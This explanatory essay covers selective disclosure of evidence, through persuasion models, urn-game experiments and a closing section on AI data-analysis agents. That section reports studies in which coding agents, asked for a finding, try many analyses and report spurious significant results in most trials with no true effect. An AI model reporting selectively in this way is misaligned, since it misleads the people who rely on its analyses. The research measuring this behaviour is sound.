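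When luck is normally distributed, not knowing N, the number of items the sender holds, can cancel only part of the benefit of selection. In one example, N is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a receiver who doesn't know which still often does better than he would with a result chosen at random. If he is strongly inclined to reject, not knowing N does him almost no harm.

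## What if the sender chooses how much evidence to produce?

In the models so far, the amount of evidence the sender holds is random. The car seller finds one report in her drawer, or three, and chooses only which to show. But drug companies choose which trials to run, and researchers choose which analyses to try and when to stop. The receiver then has to guess how much the sender searched for evidence as well as what she left out.

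Suppose an inventor wants to sell a hospital's buyer as many units of a new device as she can. One in four such devices works, and neither of them knows whether this one does. She can design any test, lenient or strict, and he can verify the design and result of any test she shows him. He orders two units if he thinks the device has at least a 1/3 chance of working, and none otherwise.

### Binding herself to one test

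With no test, the buyer's belief is 1/4 and he orders nothing. Suppose the inventor could bind herself to run one test and report the result whatever it was. With a perfect test, she would sell two units for a quarter of devices, or 0.5 units per device on average. She does better with a lenient test that passes every working device and two-thirds of the others. Of 12 devices, the three that work pass, and so do six of the nine that don't. A third of the passing devices work, so the buyer orders two units whenever a device passes, and she sells 1.5 units per device on average. If the test were any more lenient, a pass would leave his belief below 1/3.

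This 1.5 is her commitment payoff, the most she could get by committing in advance to one experiment and to reporting whatever it finds. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the idea in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion. The inventor gains by controlling how much the buyer can learn, even though she doesn't lie and he reads each result correctly.

### Repeating the test in secret

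Suppose instead that she tests in private and the buyer sees only what she chooses to show. If she runs the lenient test twice, a device that doesn't work passes at least once with probability 8/9. A buyer who expects two runs and sees a single pass then puts the chance that the device works at 3/11 and orders nothing.

She can repair this with a stricter test. Let z be the chance that a device that doesn't work fails a single run, and let νₖ be the chance that she is able to run the test k times. For a pass to mean exactly 1/3, such a device has to fail every run with probability 1/3:

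ν₁z + ν₂z² + ν₃z³ + … = 1/3.

Suppose she can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on, and only she knows the number. Then z is 1/2. After seeing one pass on this test, the buyer puts the chance that the device works at 1/3, which is enough for an order. The estimate would be 0.4 if the buyer didn't allow for hidden failures. Inventors who can run only one test sell 62.5% of their devices, and those who can run five sell about 98%. The average is 75%, the same as with commitment.

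Arieli and Stewart (2025) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* that this works quite generally, under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have some response to unexpected evidence that the sender likes no better than anything the receiver does in the commitment solution. Here that response is to order nothing. Such a response always exists if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state.

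When her wishes do depend on the state, the evidence she shows can point the wrong way. In an example from a revised version, Arieli and Stewart (2026) consider a sender who wants the receiver to lean toward the truth without becoming too confident. She uses one of her three experiments to learn which of two equally likely states is true and the other two to generate noisy signals, one of which she shows. Taken at face value, the signal she uses to indicate the first state would put that state's probability at 0.42. But she shows it whenever she can if the first state is true, and only when she has no choice if it isn't, so the correct probability is 2/3.

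### When she would rather prove more

Now let the buyer order three units if he thinks the device has at least a 2/3 chance of working. The lenient test is still the best one to commit to, and the commitment payoff is still 1.5. Revealing the truth about every device would sell 0.75 units on average.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one experiment in public and may then run more in private. Its motivating example is the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. The paper cites Merck's delay in releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

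Suppose the inventor runs the lenient test in public and then learns whether she has a spare test, which she does with probability 2/3. If the device passed, an inventor with a spare test can use it to run a perfect test in private. She shows the result if the device works, which sells three units instead of two, and otherwise says nothing. Her silence therefore makes the buyer more doubtful. Of the nine devices that pass in public, two work and belong to inventors who can now prove it. Only one of the other seven works, so after silence the buyer believes the device works with probability 1/7 and orders nothing.

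Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender would gain by proving one of the states it leaves possible. A belief of 1/3 is non-credible here because the buyer orders two units at that belief but would order three if the sender proved that the device works. When the buyer could order only two units, the same belief was credible, since proof couldn't have increased the order. Dai and colleagues study what the sender can achieve in settings like this one, where she always wants a higher action and the receiver takes higher actions in better states. They prove that if her optimal experiment leads only to credible beliefs, she can reach the commitment payoff however uncertain the receiver is about her spare tests. If it can lead to a non-credible belief, then for some patterns of that uncertainty, her payoff in every equilibrium is below the commitment payoff by at least some fixed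 amount.

The proof compares senders who have different numbers of spare tests. A sender with one more test can copy everything a sender with fewer does, then use the last test to learn the truth and show the result only if it helps. If senders were getting close to the commitment payoff, each of many extra tests would raise the sender's payoff by a fixed amount. With enough extra tests, the inventor who has the most would have to sell more than three units per device, which is impossible.

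When the inventor has at most one spare test, her best equilibrium starts with a stricter public test, which only a third of the devices that don't work pass. Six of the 12 devices then pass, and three of those work. If she has a spare test, she privately runs one that every working device and half of the others pass.

| After a public pass | Devices that work | Devices that don't | Buyer's belief | Units ordered |
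|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a second pass | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 3 |
| Shows nothing more | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |

The 12 devices sell for 15 units in total, or 1.25 each. Inventors with a spare test average 1.375 and those without one average 1, both less than the 1.5 they would get if the buyer knew nobody had a spare test.

More generally, if p is the chance that she has no spare test, Dai and colleagues' formula gives her at most the larger of 1.5 − 0.75p and 1.125 + 0.375p. This maximum is lowest at p = 1/3 and is 1.5 when p is 0 or 1. As with the car reports, she loses because the receiver doesn't know how many tests she has. In more extreme examples, the sender can lose nearly all of the difference between the commitment payoff and what full disclosure would give her.

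Uncertainty and a non-credible belief together don't always hurt her, though. If half of all devices worked initially, she could skip the public test and run only the private one in the table. She would sell 2.5 units per device, which equals her commitment payoff at that starting point. Dai and colleagues give a similar example but show that such equilibria fail once the buyer thinks many different numbers of spare tests are sufficiently likely.

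### Proving that there is nothing more

If the buyer knows exactly how many spare tests the inventor has, she can use them all on tests that reveal nothing about the device, such as flipping a coin, and show him every result. He can then count the results and see that she has hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that a sender whose capacity is known therefore gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If the receiver is only almost certain of the sender's capacity, the sender still gets close to that payoff in some equilibrium.

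A buyer who doesn't know how many tests were run learns little from a few results, because the inventor may have run others. The inventor would therefore pay for a way to show that no further tests were possible, such as handing over her only prototype. In the example with p = 1/3, this proof would be worth up to 0.25 units per device.

But she has to arrange it before she chooses the public test. Suppose she has already run the stricter test from the table, the device has passed, and she finds that she has no spare test. Proving this would raise the buyer's belief from 1/3 to 1/2, but he would still order two units. Proving it in advance lets her use the lenient test, which more devices pass. If the buyer could order at most two units, even advance proof would not help her, because the lenient test already gives her the commitment payoff.

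### Why the two results differ

Arieli and Stewart's 2025 result seems to contradict the result of Dai and colleagues. It implies that an inventor who tests entirely in private can still average 1.5 units when the buyer can order three. In the equilibrium with z = 1/2, she shows one pass and he orders two units. An inventor with two tests could use one to prove that the device works, which should sell three units.

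The buyer's response stops her. He doesn't expect to see such a proof, and Arieli and Stewart's definition of equilibrium lets a receiver believe anything after an unexpected report. In this equilibrium, he would conclude that the device doesn't work even after seeing conclusive proof that it does. Dai and colleagues rule this out by requiring him to give zero probability to any state that the evidence excludes. He then has to order three units, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

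The stricter requirement is easier to defend because verifiable evidence is supposed to limit what a receiver can believe. Arieli and Stewart impose it in a section added to the 2026 version. They find that the commitment payoff is still achievable if the receiver always has a suitable punishment that is consistent with the evidence. When the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, this condition is the same as requiring every belief in the commitment solution to be credible, so the two papers now agree on when the payoff is achievable.

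In both models, only the sender learns how many private experiments she can run. Their other differences matter less. Arieli and Stewart find that their results also hold if the sender sees each outcome before choosing the next experiment, as she does in the model of Dai and colleagues. Most of Dai and colleagues' results hold without the public experiment if the sender can always run at least one private experiment.

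It does matter if the sender might have no private experiments at all. Without a public test, an inventor who can't run any experiments has to stay silent. Silence must lead to no order, because otherwise nobody would show a weak result. Some working devices therefore go unsold, whereas all of them sell in the commitment solution. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can reach the commitment payoff only if, in every state, the commitment solution is at least as likely to lead to her least favorite response as she is to have no experiments. In this example, the commitment solution never leads to that response when the device works, so even a small chance of having no experiments lowers her payoff.

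Arieli and Stewart show that there is an equilibrium that is good for the sender, while Dai and colleagues show when there is none. Even when such an equilibrium exists, the players may not play it. If there is no upper limit on how many spare tests the inventor might have, Dai and colleagues find that there is always another equilibrium in which she publicly reveals the truth and sells only 0.75 units on average. The truth-leaning rule that Hart and Gao use to choose among equilibria does little to narrow the choice here, because the receiver is also unsure which experiments the sender ran. Dai and colleagues leave open whether another rule could determine which equilibrium is played.

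### When tests cost money

If tests are free, the receiver can easily suspect that the sender ran many of them. If tests cost money, he can estimate how many would have been worth running. But the sender can work this out too, and she may pay for tests only because he expects them.

Suppose half of all devices work, and a buyer pays in proportion to his belief that the inventor's device works. If he can watch the testing, the results can't raise his belief on average, so the inventor has no reason to pay for any tests. If he can't watch and expects no tests, she can secretly run one that is right two-thirds of the time. A pass raises his belief from 1/2 to 2/3, and she hides a fail. This raises his belief by 1/12 on average, so she will run the test if it costs less than that gain is worth. The buyer then learns to expect tests, and he suspects that an inventor who shows none is hiding failures.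 His average belief is back to 1/2, but she is now paying for tests.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, reaches this conclusion in a more general model and calls it the cost of proving your honesty. When the receiver can't observe the sender's research effort, the sender does more research, discloses everything she finds and is strictly worse off. The additional research may be good for society, so a rule that forces senders to disclose all their results can do harm by removing their reason to do it. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, where such a rule is more attractive.

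Full disclosure in Henry's model depends on the sender fixing the amount of research in advance. The receiver can then work out how many results there should be, and unraveling leads her to disclose them all. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), the sender decides after each result whether to run another experiment. The receiver can still work out her plan, but the number of experiments now depends on results he hasn't seen.

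In their model, the receiver accepts the sender's case if she shows a required number of favorable results, called the standard of evidence. A high standard works because a sender with a bad case is more likely than one with a good case to become discouraged and give up before she reaches it.

The buyer's standard depends on how much a test costs. Suppose that half of all devices work, each test is right three-quarters of the time, and an order is worth $100,000 to the inventor. The buyer orders if he thinks the probability that the device works is at least 3/4. If a test costs $40,000, an inventor whose first test fails gives up, so the buyer can infer that a reported pass came from a first test. One pass is therefore enough to raise his belief to 3/4 and secure the order.

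If a test costs $16,000, one pass is worthless as evidence. Even an inventor who knew that her device didn't work would need only four tests on average to get a pass, at a cost of $64,000, so every inventor keeps going until she has one. If the buyer required two passes, she would give up if the first two tests failed, but two passes would raise his belief that the device works to only 0.68. If he requires three, she gives up if the first test fails, or if the first passes and the next three all fail. Three passes then raise his belief to 0.84, compared with 0.96 if he knew she had run no other tests.

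| | $40,000 a test, in private | $16,000 a test, in private | $16,000 a test, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes needed | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Belief when the buyer orders | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Chance of an order | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Average number of tests | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Inventor's average profit | $10,000 | $3,100 | $34,000 |

Cheaper tests therefore leave the inventor worse off if she tests in private, because meeting the buyer's higher standard costs her more than she saves. She would give up most of the value of her testing budget to let the buyer watch her tests. The buyer prefers private testing because his orders then rest on better evidence. When she tests in public, he orders at a belief of exactly 3/4, where he is indifferent between ordering and not.

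Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) find the same pattern in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, where the sender can also design each experiment. If we set aside equilibria that are worse for everyone, the sender persuades the receiver less often with private experimentation than with public experimentation, and the receiver gets better information. The receiver's decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise.

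All of this assumes that the sender can show as many results as she likes. If the inventor whose tests cost $16,000 each could show only two results, the buyer's belief could never rise above 0.68, so he would never order. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that when the number of results a sender can show is limited, persuasion is impossible if the stakes are too high or the costs too low. Costs might be too low for a researcher whose AI agents can repeat a statistical test for almost nothing. In the paper's application to academic publishing, limited space gives editors a reason to insist on restrictive standards, and it can also keep out new methods that are objectively better.

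### What she can prove affects what she learns

In the models above, the inventor can always prove how she designed a test and what it found. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender can learn as much as she likes for free but can't prove how she learned it. She can prove only certain things about what she now believes, for example with a certificate that the device has at least a 50% chance of working.

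In Escudé's example the starting belief is again 1/4. The sender gets nothing if the receiver's belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If she could commit, she would choose a test that leaves the belief at either 0 or 0.8, for an average payoff of 0.94.

This plan fails if the sender has only the 50% certificate. A device with a 50% chance of working earns the same certificate as one with an 80% chance, and she can secretly make her test more lenient so that more devices qualify. The receiver expects this and takes the certificate to mean exactly a 50% chance. She therefore has no reason to aim higher, and she chooses a test that leaves her own belief that the device works at either 0% or 50%. The receiver ends up knowing everything she knows, but she has chosen to learn little.

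| What the sender can prove | Her belief after testing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anything, since he ignores what she says | 0 |
| At least a 50% chance | 0 or 0.5 | 0.50 |
| At least a 50% or a 90% chance | 0 or 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Only that it certainly works | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |
| Her exact belief | 0 or 0.8 | 0.94 |

Being able to prove more works like having more commitment power, and a sender who can prove her exact belief gets the full commitment payoff. The receiver does best when the sender can prove her belief only if she is certain, because she then has to learn the truth to persuade him of anything. In this example, the sender also prefers this to having only the 50% certificate.

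Escudé proves that more ways of proving things never hurt a sender who could already prove something good enough to improve on the starting belief, but they can hurt other senders. Suppose the receiver starts with a belief of 1/2 that a device works, and the sender gets 2 if his final belief is at least 0.4 and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If she can't prove anything, she can remain ignorant, leave his belief at 1/2 and get 2. Now suppose a certificate becomes available for devices with at least a 90% chance of working. If the receiver's belief stayed at 1/2 when she showed no certificate, she would try for one and claim ignorance whenever she failed. He therefore assumes that a sender without a certificate tried and failed. She gets the certificate, and a payoff of 3, with probability 5/9, and otherwise gets 0, so her average payoff falls to 5/3. She would be better off if she could prove that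 she had never tried for the certificate.

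## Do people select evidence and discount it as the models predict?

In the models, senders care only about raising the receiver's belief, and receivers correctly account for how senders choose evidence. Farina and colleagues tested both assumptions on 414 students from Columbia University and New York University. Most senders selected evidence much as predicted, although a few passed up chances to mislead. Receivers discounted the evidence they saw, but not enough to account for how it was selected.

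### The experiment

The students played 30 rounds of the game with the red and yellow urns, changing partners at random every round. Half of the students were senders, who also saw the color of the urn, and half were receivers. After seeing the sender's report, the receiver said how likely he thought it was that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher his answer was, while the receiver did best by stating his honest belief.

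Each student played one of six versions, in which K was 1 or 3 and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers. After each round, both players saw the color of the urn and every ball the sender had held, so receivers had many chances to learn what senders left out. Farina and colleagues analyzed the last 15 rounds, when the students knew the game.

### From hiding to selecting

When N equaled K, so that senders could only hide letters, they left 34% of their spaces empty with K = 1 and 37% with K = 3. In equilibrium they may hide Ds, since an empty space counts as a D. But hiding every D would have left only 22% and 27% of the spaces empty, so some senders also hid better letters.

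With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, senders hardly ever left a space empty. The table also gives the average grade of their reports, counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or an empty space as 1.

| | Spaces filled | Average grade | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
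| K = 3, N = 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

Across all six versions, 56% of senders made the predicted choice in at least 80% of the later rounds, and 24% made it every time.

Earlier experiments also found that senders hide more than unraveling predicts, and Farina and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades with the same result. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) looked for the cause using a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold what they knew. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. When asked what they expected receivers to do, senders were accurate on average. The senders who withheld most were those who expected to gain by it, so the failure of unraveling began with the receivers.

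Senders sometimes misjudge receivers. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavorable information when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute, particularly when the sender had disclosed the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

### Senders who avoid misleading

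Although senders hid too many letters when N equaled K, their reports told receivers more than predicted in five of the six versions. The next table measures this by informativeness, the correlation between the color of the urn and the receiver's answer. The middle column gives the figure for an ideal receiver who knew how senders in that version behaved, and the last column gives the figure for the students. (The predictions are for the balls that senders happened to draw, so they differ a little from the theoretical values.)

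| | Predicted | What senders conveyed | What receivers took in |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The results differ most from the predictions at N = 50, where nearly every sender had enough As to fill her report whatever the color of the urn. To find out why, Farina and colleagues compared each sender's reports with the best ones she could have made, separately for red and yellow urns, and used an algorithm to sort the senders into three groups. The largest group behaved almost exactly as predicted. A smaller group, whom the researchers call deception-averse, showed their best letters when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow.

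With K = 3, this group made up three of 33 senders (9%) when N was 10 and six of 35 (17%) when N was 50. These numbers are small, but a similar group appeared in every version of the game, and also when Farina and colleagues changed the number of groups or the way they measured behavior.

Confusion probably doesn't explain this, because the same senders chose the right letters when the urn was red. Their restraint also cost them money. With K = 3 and N = 10, they averaged 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who played as predicted. Over 30 rounds, a difference of that size would come to about $10, in an experiment that paid $30.51 on average.

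A few such senders can greatly change what an A means. If K is 1, N is 50 and every sender shows an A, informativeness is close to zero. If 17% of the senders with yellow urns instead refuse to show an A, any other letter proves that the urn is yellow, and informativeness rises to about 0.3.

Senders had also revealed more than predicted in earlier experiments on "cheap talk", where senders can say anything and receivers can't check it. Cai and Wang (2006) attributed this to a dislike of lying. Nobody could lie in the urn game, so the dislike seems to extend to misleading people with true evidence. Most earlier disclosure experiments could not have detected this because the models predicted that senders, who could prove the truth, would reveal everything. Senders could depart from that prediction only by revealing too little.

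In real disclosure, a sender who dislikes deceiving others may find it harder to avoid doing so. The students saw the color of the urn, so they always knew which letters would mislead. A drug company with mixed trial results may not know whether its drug works, and it can select the favorable trials while sincerely believing that it does.

### How much receivers discount

Receivers understood that a good letter means less when it comes from a larger pool. After seeing a single A, their average answer was 0.82 when the sender had one ball, which is right if she shows what she has. When she had 50 balls, their average answer was 0.64, above the 0.50 that would have been right if every sender had shown her best letter.

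Because some senders held back As, an A was better evidence than the theory implies. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers' answers with the best answers given what senders in that version actually did. The table gives the average error on a scale of 0 to 100, where a positive number means receivers were too optimistic.

| | All reports | Reports with no empty spaces | Empty reports |
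|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | very rare |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | very rare |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | very rare |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | very rare |

Receivers were too optimistic on average in all six versions, though the evidence is weaker with K = 3 and N = 10 (p = 0.09). When they saw all three of a sender's balls, they showed no clear bias.

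Receivers also discounted too little when Farina and colleagues compared reports with the same average grade. With K = 1, they lowered their answers by about 19 points when N rose from 1 to 10, but should have lowered them by 29. With K = 3, they lowered them by 28 points when N rose from 3 to 50, but should have lowered them by 43. They made about two-thirds of the correction in both cases, and about four-fifths with K = 3 and N = 10.

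Errors after empty reports and after selected ones were similar in size, and only one comparison between them showed a statistically clear difference. But selection caused more error overall because receivers encountered it far more often. Senders hid something in only about a third of cases when N equaled K, but nearly every report was a selection when N was 10 or 50.

These errors undid much of what the deception-averse senders had contributed. With K = 3 and N = 50, senders conveyed almost twice as much as predicted, but receivers took in less than the prediction. Raising K should always help a receiver, but at N = 50 the students took in slightly less with K = 3 than with K = 1. (The difference is small enough to be due to chance.)

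### Taking the evidence at face value

Farina and colleagues show that a simple mixture of two kinds of receivers can account for the pattern. Some correctly allow for what senders do, while the others naively take every report at face value, even an empty one. The proportion of naive receivers is the same in every version.

The letters on the urns explain why hiding and selecting would produce errors of the same size. Suppose K and N are both 1 and senders hide only Ds. Silence should lower the receiver's belief to 0.18, but a naive receiver's belief stays at 0.50. Now suppose N is 50 and the sender shows an A. The receiver's belief should stay at about 0.50, but a naive receiver's rises to 0.82. The naive receiver's belief is 32 points too high in both cases. If a little under a third of receivers were naive, the average error would be about 10 points in each case, close to the 9.9 and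 10.1 in the table.

The mixture doesn't explain every error. When K and N were both 1, receivers who saw the sender's only ball were also 5 points too optimistic, even though taking that ball at face value is correct if senders play as predicted.

The same averages could arise if every receiver made part of the correction. Enke's experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) helps to distinguish the two explanations because it estimates a rule for each person. It also replaces the persuader with a computer. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and each subject had to estimate their average. The subject saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the subject all the other numbers on the guessed side, adding some from the opposite side if there were fewer than three. Subjects knew how the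 computer selected the numbers and had to answer questions about it before starting.

If a subject had guessed "above 100", any number he didn't see was therefore 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 on average. In one task, most subjects saw 150 first and then 110, 150 and 110. Counting the two missing numbers as 70 each gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the four visible ones gives 130. The average answer was 119. In a control group, where the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number, the average answer was 110.

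Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for an answer that ignores the missing numbers. The 74 subjects who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. But across this and two similar versions of the experiment, 60% of subjects were best described by a score of exactly 0 or exactly 1. This supports the idea that people are a mixture of these two types, although a large minority fit neither.

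Enke then asked whether people forget about the missing numbers or remember them but struggle to correct for them. In one version, the computer showed four numbers at random and withheld four others, so there was no selection to correct for, and the best guess for each missing number was 100. Many subjects still averaged the numbers they could see.

In another comparison, Enke made the visible numbers harder to work with but arranged that, for anyone who had guessed "above 100", a missing number was always 70. Neglect rose, even though the missing numbers were as easy to work out as before. A short on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut neglect by about half. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing numbers.

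Experience corrects the error less reliably. Enke gave some subjects six practice tasks and told them the true average after each one, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as before. In the urn game, receivers saw the hidden balls after every round. In many versions they grew more skeptical over the session, but they were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds.

### Who chose the evidence

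Enke's computer followed a fixed rule and had nothing to gain, and people might be more careful with a sender who has something to gain. In the market experiment in *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects*, sellers offered a gamble with two possible outcomes, and buyers learned one of them before bidding. Buyers bid less when the seller chose which outcome to disclose than in a control condition, so they allowed for the seller's motives. But they still paid more, relative to the gamble's worth, when the seller disclosed the higher outcome.

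In Degan, Li and Xie's *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), a persuader sought a decision-maker's approval for a project. The persuader sometimes had private information he could use to choose his evidence, and the decision-maker faced either a person or a computer program. The results fit the theory, in which the possibility of selection hurts a decision-maker who leans against approval but not one who is roughly neutral. Farina and colleagues cite Brown and Fragiadakis's *Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction* (2019) as another comparison of strategic with random selection. Neither experiment varies K and N, so they can show whether strategic selection matters but not how its effect grows with the size of the pool.

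### What a disclosure mandate would do

The usual remedy for hidden evidence is to make senders disclose it. In the urn game, this would mean requiring them to fill all K spaces. When N is 10 or 50, the rule would change little, because senders already fill nearly all the spaces. They could also still choose which balls to show, so a sender with 50 balls and room for three could comply by showing three As.

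When N equals K, the rule would force senders to show everything, including the bad letters that they now hide from naive receivers. But it would also stop deception-averse senders from holding back a good letter when the urn is yellow, and a receiver who understands this behavior can learn from it. For an ideal receiver, the two effects nearly cancel. The informativeness of senders' reports would fall from 0.46 to 0.44 with K and N both equal to 1, and from 0.73 to 0.69 with both equal to 3.

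Real receivers might still gain if they find complete evidence easier to interpret. Farina and colleagues simulated this for K = N = 1, with 55% of senders playing as predicted, 18% averse to deception and 27% somewhere in between. Without a mandate, the simulated receivers took in 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the experiment. The figure stayed at 0.32 with a mandate if receivers responded to each letter as before. It rose to 0.34 when Farina and colleagues assumed that receivers would respond correctly on average, with as much random error as before.

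The gain is small, but its size depends on who the senders are. If fewer senders were averse to deception, a mandate would destroy less information and help more. The student senders had only a few dollars at stake in each session, and people whose jobs depend on persuading others may well be less averse to deceiving them.

### When receivers don't know N

Farina and colleagues told receivers what N was so that they could measure selection neglect by itself. An answer of 0.73 after a single A is far too optimistic for a receiver who knows that the sender had 50 balls, but exactly right for one who believes that she had four. Without knowing what a receiver believed about N, an experimenter couldn't tell a naive receiver from a careful one who had guessed N wrong. Because receivers were told N, the experiment doesn't test how people respond to a pool of unknown size.

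King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, came closer to that question by studying buyers who didn't know how much the seller knew. This resembles Dye's model, in which investors can't tell whether a silent manager has learned anything. Judging a report that someone may have picked from ten items or from 50 is a different problem.

Enke's results give some reason to expect larger errors when N is unknown. His subjects knew that there were six numbers and could count how many were missing, yet many ignored the missing ones. A receiver who doesn't know N can't do this count, and reminding him to think about missing items helps less when there may not be any. But receivers who distrust the sender might think she has more evidence than she does and discount what she shows too much, which would hurt senders who have shown everything.

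An experimenter could find out by giving senders 1, 10 or 50 balls and telling receivers only how likely each number was. With K = 1, the experiment could also show whether senders who have a B and a C but no A sometimes show the C, as the theory predicts. A sender would show the C only if she expected receivers to think carefully about the balls she hadn't shown.

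## Do AI systems report selectively from the analyses they run?

An AI agent that analyzes data can be a sender much like the used-car seller. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a behavioral dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and led with the strongest result, that people with more education reported fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). The p-value is the chance of finding a pattern at least that strong if no real pattern exists, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. Anyone with the data can reproduce this result, but nine unrelated variables make 36 pairs, and the smallest of 36 independent p-values falls below 0.019 about half the time by chance.

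These agents are language models that write code, run it and decide what to try next. They can try many analyses for almost no money. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), testing one more configuration in an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies. The paper includes a simulation that runs a single experiment under 2,430 specifications. The analysis an agent reports may be sound, and its code may run without errors, but someone who sees only the report seldom learns how many other analyses the agent tried.

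### What one supporting result is worth

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. An analysis supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false, and an agent shows one supporting result whenever it has one. If the agent ran a single analysis, a reader who sees a supporting result should believe the claim with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 0.94. If it ran twenty independent analyses, a true claim would almost always produce at least one supporting result, but a false claim would produce one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. The reader should then believe the claim with probability only 0.61.

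| Independent analyses run | Chance of a supporting result if the claim is false | Belief after a supporting result | Belief after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 20, equally likely | 35% | 0.72 | 0.13 |

A reader who thinks the agent is equally likely to have run one analysis or twenty should believe the claim with probability 0.72. This is less than 0.78, the average of 0.94 and 0.61, because agents that run twenty analyses more often have a supporting result to report, and only about a third of the supporting results come from agents that ran one. An agent that ran a single planned analysis therefore loses credibility, like the seller whose only report was a pass, and can't regain it by pointing to the quality of the analysis.

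Analyses of one dataset aren't independent, because they share the same people and sampling error. If all twenty always agreed, they would amount to one analysis and the belief would be 0.94. If they overlapped so much that they gave a false claim only as many chances to look true as five independent analyses would, the belief would be about 0.82. The figure of 0.61 is therefore too low when an agent tries twenty slightly different versions of the same regression.

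But overlap also weakens a report that contains several supporting results. Three successes from three independent datasets, with no others tried, would raise the belief to 0.9998. Three successes picked from twenty independent analyses would still raise it to 0.93, because twenty such analyses of a false claim would produce three or more successes only 7.5% of the time. If three analyses of one dataset always agree and the agent ran nothing else, three successes would raise the belief only to 0.94, the same as one success would.

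### Agents asked for a finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents find an effect where none exists. They simulated 100 randomized trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes recorded after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and let them choose the outcome, participants and regression.

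An agent that fixed one analysis in advance would have reported a significant result in about 5% of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and its weaker GPT-6-Luna in 98%. An agent that tested each outcome once at each follow-up and reported the best result would find a significant result in 60% of trials if those 18 tests were independent. It would take 76 independent tests to reach Luna's rate, so Luna must have varied other parts of the analysis as well as the outcome.

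Each analysis was fine by itself, and a reviewer who checked the code for mistakes would have found nothing to object to. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new data that again contained no effects, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant.

They also simulated trials in which the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, and Luna reported a significant result in every one. In 12 of 99 cases, it picked an outcome that the program hadn't affected. Since Luna reports a significant result 100% of the time when the program works and 98% of the time when it doesn't, such a report alone should move a reader's belief that the program works from 0.50 to 0.505. Luna is like the sender with 50 balls, who can show an A whatever the color of the urn.

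Simulated data could encourage unusual behavior, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published studies. They shuffled which participants were listed as treated in two of the studies and invented a treatment for the third. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 datasets.

These rates are high for a mild request. The agent was even asked to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, though it still had to report a finding. An agent that has to estimate one effect in one specified way has much less to choose from, so the 54% to 98% range doesn't apply there.

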